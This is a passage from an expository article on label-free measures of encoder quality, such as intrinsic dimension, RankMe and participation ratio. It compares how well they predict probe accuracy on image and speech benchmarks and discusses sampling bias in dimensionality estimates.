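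The table gives the rank correlations for three of the measures. Self-Cluster is 0 if the feature vectors, scaled to length 1, are spread uniformly over a sphere, and 1 if they are all the same. A useful correlation would therefore be negative, as it would for intrinsic dimension.

| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension: linear | Nearest neighbour | RankMe: linear | Nearest neighbour | Self-Cluster: linear | Nearest neighbour |
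|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −0.60 | −0.55 | 0.24 | 0.34 | −0.18 | −0.53 |
| ImageNet | −0.63 | −0.67 | 0.22 | 0.37 | −0.09 | −0.44 |
| Food-101 | −0.37 | −0.37 | 0.38 | 0.47 | −0.30 | −0.58 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.76 | −0.69 | 0.09 | 0.31 | −0.26 | −0.55 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18 | −0.21 | 0.46 | 0.54 | −0.27 | −0.60 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.09 | −0.36 |

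Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that low intrinsic dimension was the most consistent indicator of accuracy. It was the only measure with a statistically significant correlation on all six datasets under the linear fit, and the correlation remained significant on five after they controlled for the number of parameters. But the correlations for scenes and satellite images are too weak to use for choosing an encoder.

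RankMe did better when the comparison included only encoders of the same architecture. Its correlation with linear accuracy was then significant in 23 of 24 combinations of architecture and dataset, usually between 0.6 and 0.9. Intrinsic dimension correlated significantly in only 16, so its advantage applies to collections of encoders with different architectures.

Much of RankMe's correlation with accuracy within an architecture may come from model size, since larger models of one design often have more features and higher accuracy. Dividing RankMe by the number of features changed the correlation from 0.90 to −0.54 for RegNet models on CIFAR-100. After this adjustment, only one of the 24 correlations was significantly positive.

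The results also depended on how the encoders had been trained. Among the 32 trained without labels, RankMe was significant on only two datasets, while Self-Cluster and intrinsic dimension were each significant on five. Among those trained with labels, Self-Cluster was significant on none. RankMe's weak result does not directly refute the original claim, which concerned features from an extra output layer. Developers usually discard that layer before releasing an encoder, so people who download the encoder normally don't have it.

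### The probe returns as the judge

These results cannot establish that a label-free measure is better than a probe, because the study used probe accuracy as the standard. A high correlation means the measure can replace that probe with less work. If the probe ranks encoders badly for some later use, a measure that reproduces its ranking will also rank them badly.

The choice of reference probe also affects which measure looks best. Self-Cluster's average correlation was −0.17 with the linear fit and −0.51 with nearest neighbours, while intrinsic dimension's was −0.46 with both. Arputharaj and colleagues explain that Self-Cluster is built from similarities between pairs of examples, which the nearest-neighbour probe also relies on. They therefore used the linear fit for their later comparisons.

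A linear fit can also favour particular measures. The condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest nonzero one, had a correlation of 0.37 with linear accuracy on Places-365 but only 0.04 with nearest-neighbour accuracy. Arputharaj and colleagues attribute most of its apparent success to the numerical behaviour of least squares. Intrinsic dimension is more convincing in this respect because it predicted both kinds of accuracy about equally well.

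Zaiem and colleagues found much worse agreement for speech. They tried two tests that use labels but don't require training a probe. For speech recognition, they took three recordings, A, B and X, where A and X contained the same sounds and B contained different ones. They counted an error if the encoder's features for X were more similar to B's than to A's. For speaker verification, they measured the similarity of two recordings and predicted that the speaker was the same if the similarity exceeded a threshold.

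On 10,000 triplets from the Buckeye recordings of spontaneous English, the nine encoders' error rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.67 with their word error rates under the convolutional probe. The paper gives a rank correlation of 0.48, but the ranks in its results table give 0.37. The Pearson correlation depends mostly on DistilHuBERT, the compressed encoder, which had the highest error rate on both measures. Without it, the correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.17.

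For speaker verification, results from the test without a probe had almost no correlation with the more powerful probe's results (Pearson −0.01, rank −0.02). HuBERT Large ranked first in the test without a probe and last with the probe.

The reference probe made a large difference here as well. These are the rank correlations calculated from the published results:

| Test without a probe | With the usual probe's results | With the replacement probe's results |
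|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, Buckeye | −0.37 | 0.37 |
| Speaker verification | 0.43 | −0.02 |

With only nine encoders, none of these values is clearly different from zero. Zaiem and colleagues liken such tests to low-capacity probes, because an encoder does well only if its features already group the classes by similarity. The evaluator still has to choose the similarity function, the examples and the layers.

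### Bias from few neurons or inputs

Geometric estimates also depend on how many features and inputs the evaluator has. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, studied the participation ratio, a relative of effective rank:

$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions. If $D$ of them are equal and the rest are zero, $\gamma=D$. They showed that with $P$ inputs and $Q$ recorded neurons, the usual estimate is approximately given by

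$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{estimate}}}\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1{\gamma}.$$

The formula assumes that all three numbers are large and that no input or neuron has much stronger responses than the others. Suppose a brain area and a network both have a true dimensionality of 100, and a researcher shows each 1,960 images. The estimate is about 61 for the brain area, with 168 recording sites, and about 93 for the network, with 4,096 features. These sample sizes, taken from the 2013 comparison of IT cortex with AlexNet, would be enough to make two representations with the same dimensionality look very different.

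The bias arises because the calculation multiplies responses from pairs of neurons and pairs of inputs, and some of these pairs contain the same neuron or input twice. Chun and colleagues remove it by averaging only over different neurons and different inputs. If each input has two recordings, they can also take the two factors from different recordings, so that independent noise averages out. On recordings from mice, macaques and people, the corrected estimate stayed nearly constant as they reduced the number of neurons or images, while the usual one fell. The true dimensionality of these brain areas is unknown, so this stability doesn't show that the estimate is right.

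For artificial encoders, the more likely problem is too few inputs, because every feature is available. Chun and colleagues tested the language model Llama 3 on up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was much too low in every layer, but it still generally rose towards the middle layers and fell afterwards. Comparisons at the same number of inputs may therefore be safe even if the values are wrong.

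Noise can instead make an estimate of intrinsic dimension too high. In a simulation where the true dimension was known, TwoNN overestimated it substantially, because noise moves points off the surface in every direction and the nearest neighbours are close enough for this to change the distances between them.

Sampling too few neurons can also reverse a similarity ranking. Kang and colleagues simulated a brain area and two models. One model resembled the brain area along its three strongest directions of variation, and the other along the next three. The second model was more similar overall by a version of CCA limited to the leading directions. With 30 neurons and 200 inputs, it appeared less similar, because a small sample mixes the weaker directions with the rest and makes the match harder to detect.

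Their correction estimates how sampling distorted the directions and reverses as much of the distortion as possible. With about 20 neurons from two identical simulated populations, it brought the similarity close to the true value of 1. But it assumes that the variances follow a power law and can recover only the leading directions.

### One representation and two labellings

A measure that ignores the labels gives the same value for every task on the same inputs. For the two original features in Example 1, the usual linear probe is 100% accurate when the label is the sign of $x_1$ but right half the time when the label is the sign of $x_1x_2$. The effective rank and intrinsic dimension are 2 in both cases.

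A label-free measure also cannot rank encoders correctly for every labelling. Suppose a second encoder outputs $x_1x_2$ and $x_2$ instead. A linear probe on its features always gets the sign of $x_1x_2$ right, but does no better than chance on the sign of $x_1$, which is now the product of the signs of the two features. The better encoder therefore depends on the labelling, while a label-free ranking stays the same. Such a ranking is wrong for one of the two labellings if it prefers either encoder, and wrong for both if it ties them.

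Encoder rankings also differ between real tasks. With the more powerful probes in the speech study, wav2vec 2.0 Large ranked second of nine encoders at transcribing Buckeye and seventh at verifying speakers. Those tasks used different recordings, so a label-free score could have differed between them. But the same recordings can be labeled by their words or by their speakers, and a label-free score would then be the same for both tasks.

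A label-free measure is most clearly right when it detects complete collapse, where every input gets the same vector, because no probe can then distinguish the classes. In other cases, the measure depends on the shape of the features being regularly related to the labels people care about. If labels are chosen by coin toss, accuracy on new examples is 50% for every encoder, so there are no differences between encoders to predict.

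That connection seems strongest for recognising common objects, where intrinsic dimension did well, and much weaker for scenes and satellite images. Someone choosing among several hundred encoders could use these measures to discard collapsed ones with little effort, but would still need labels from the intended task to rank the rest.
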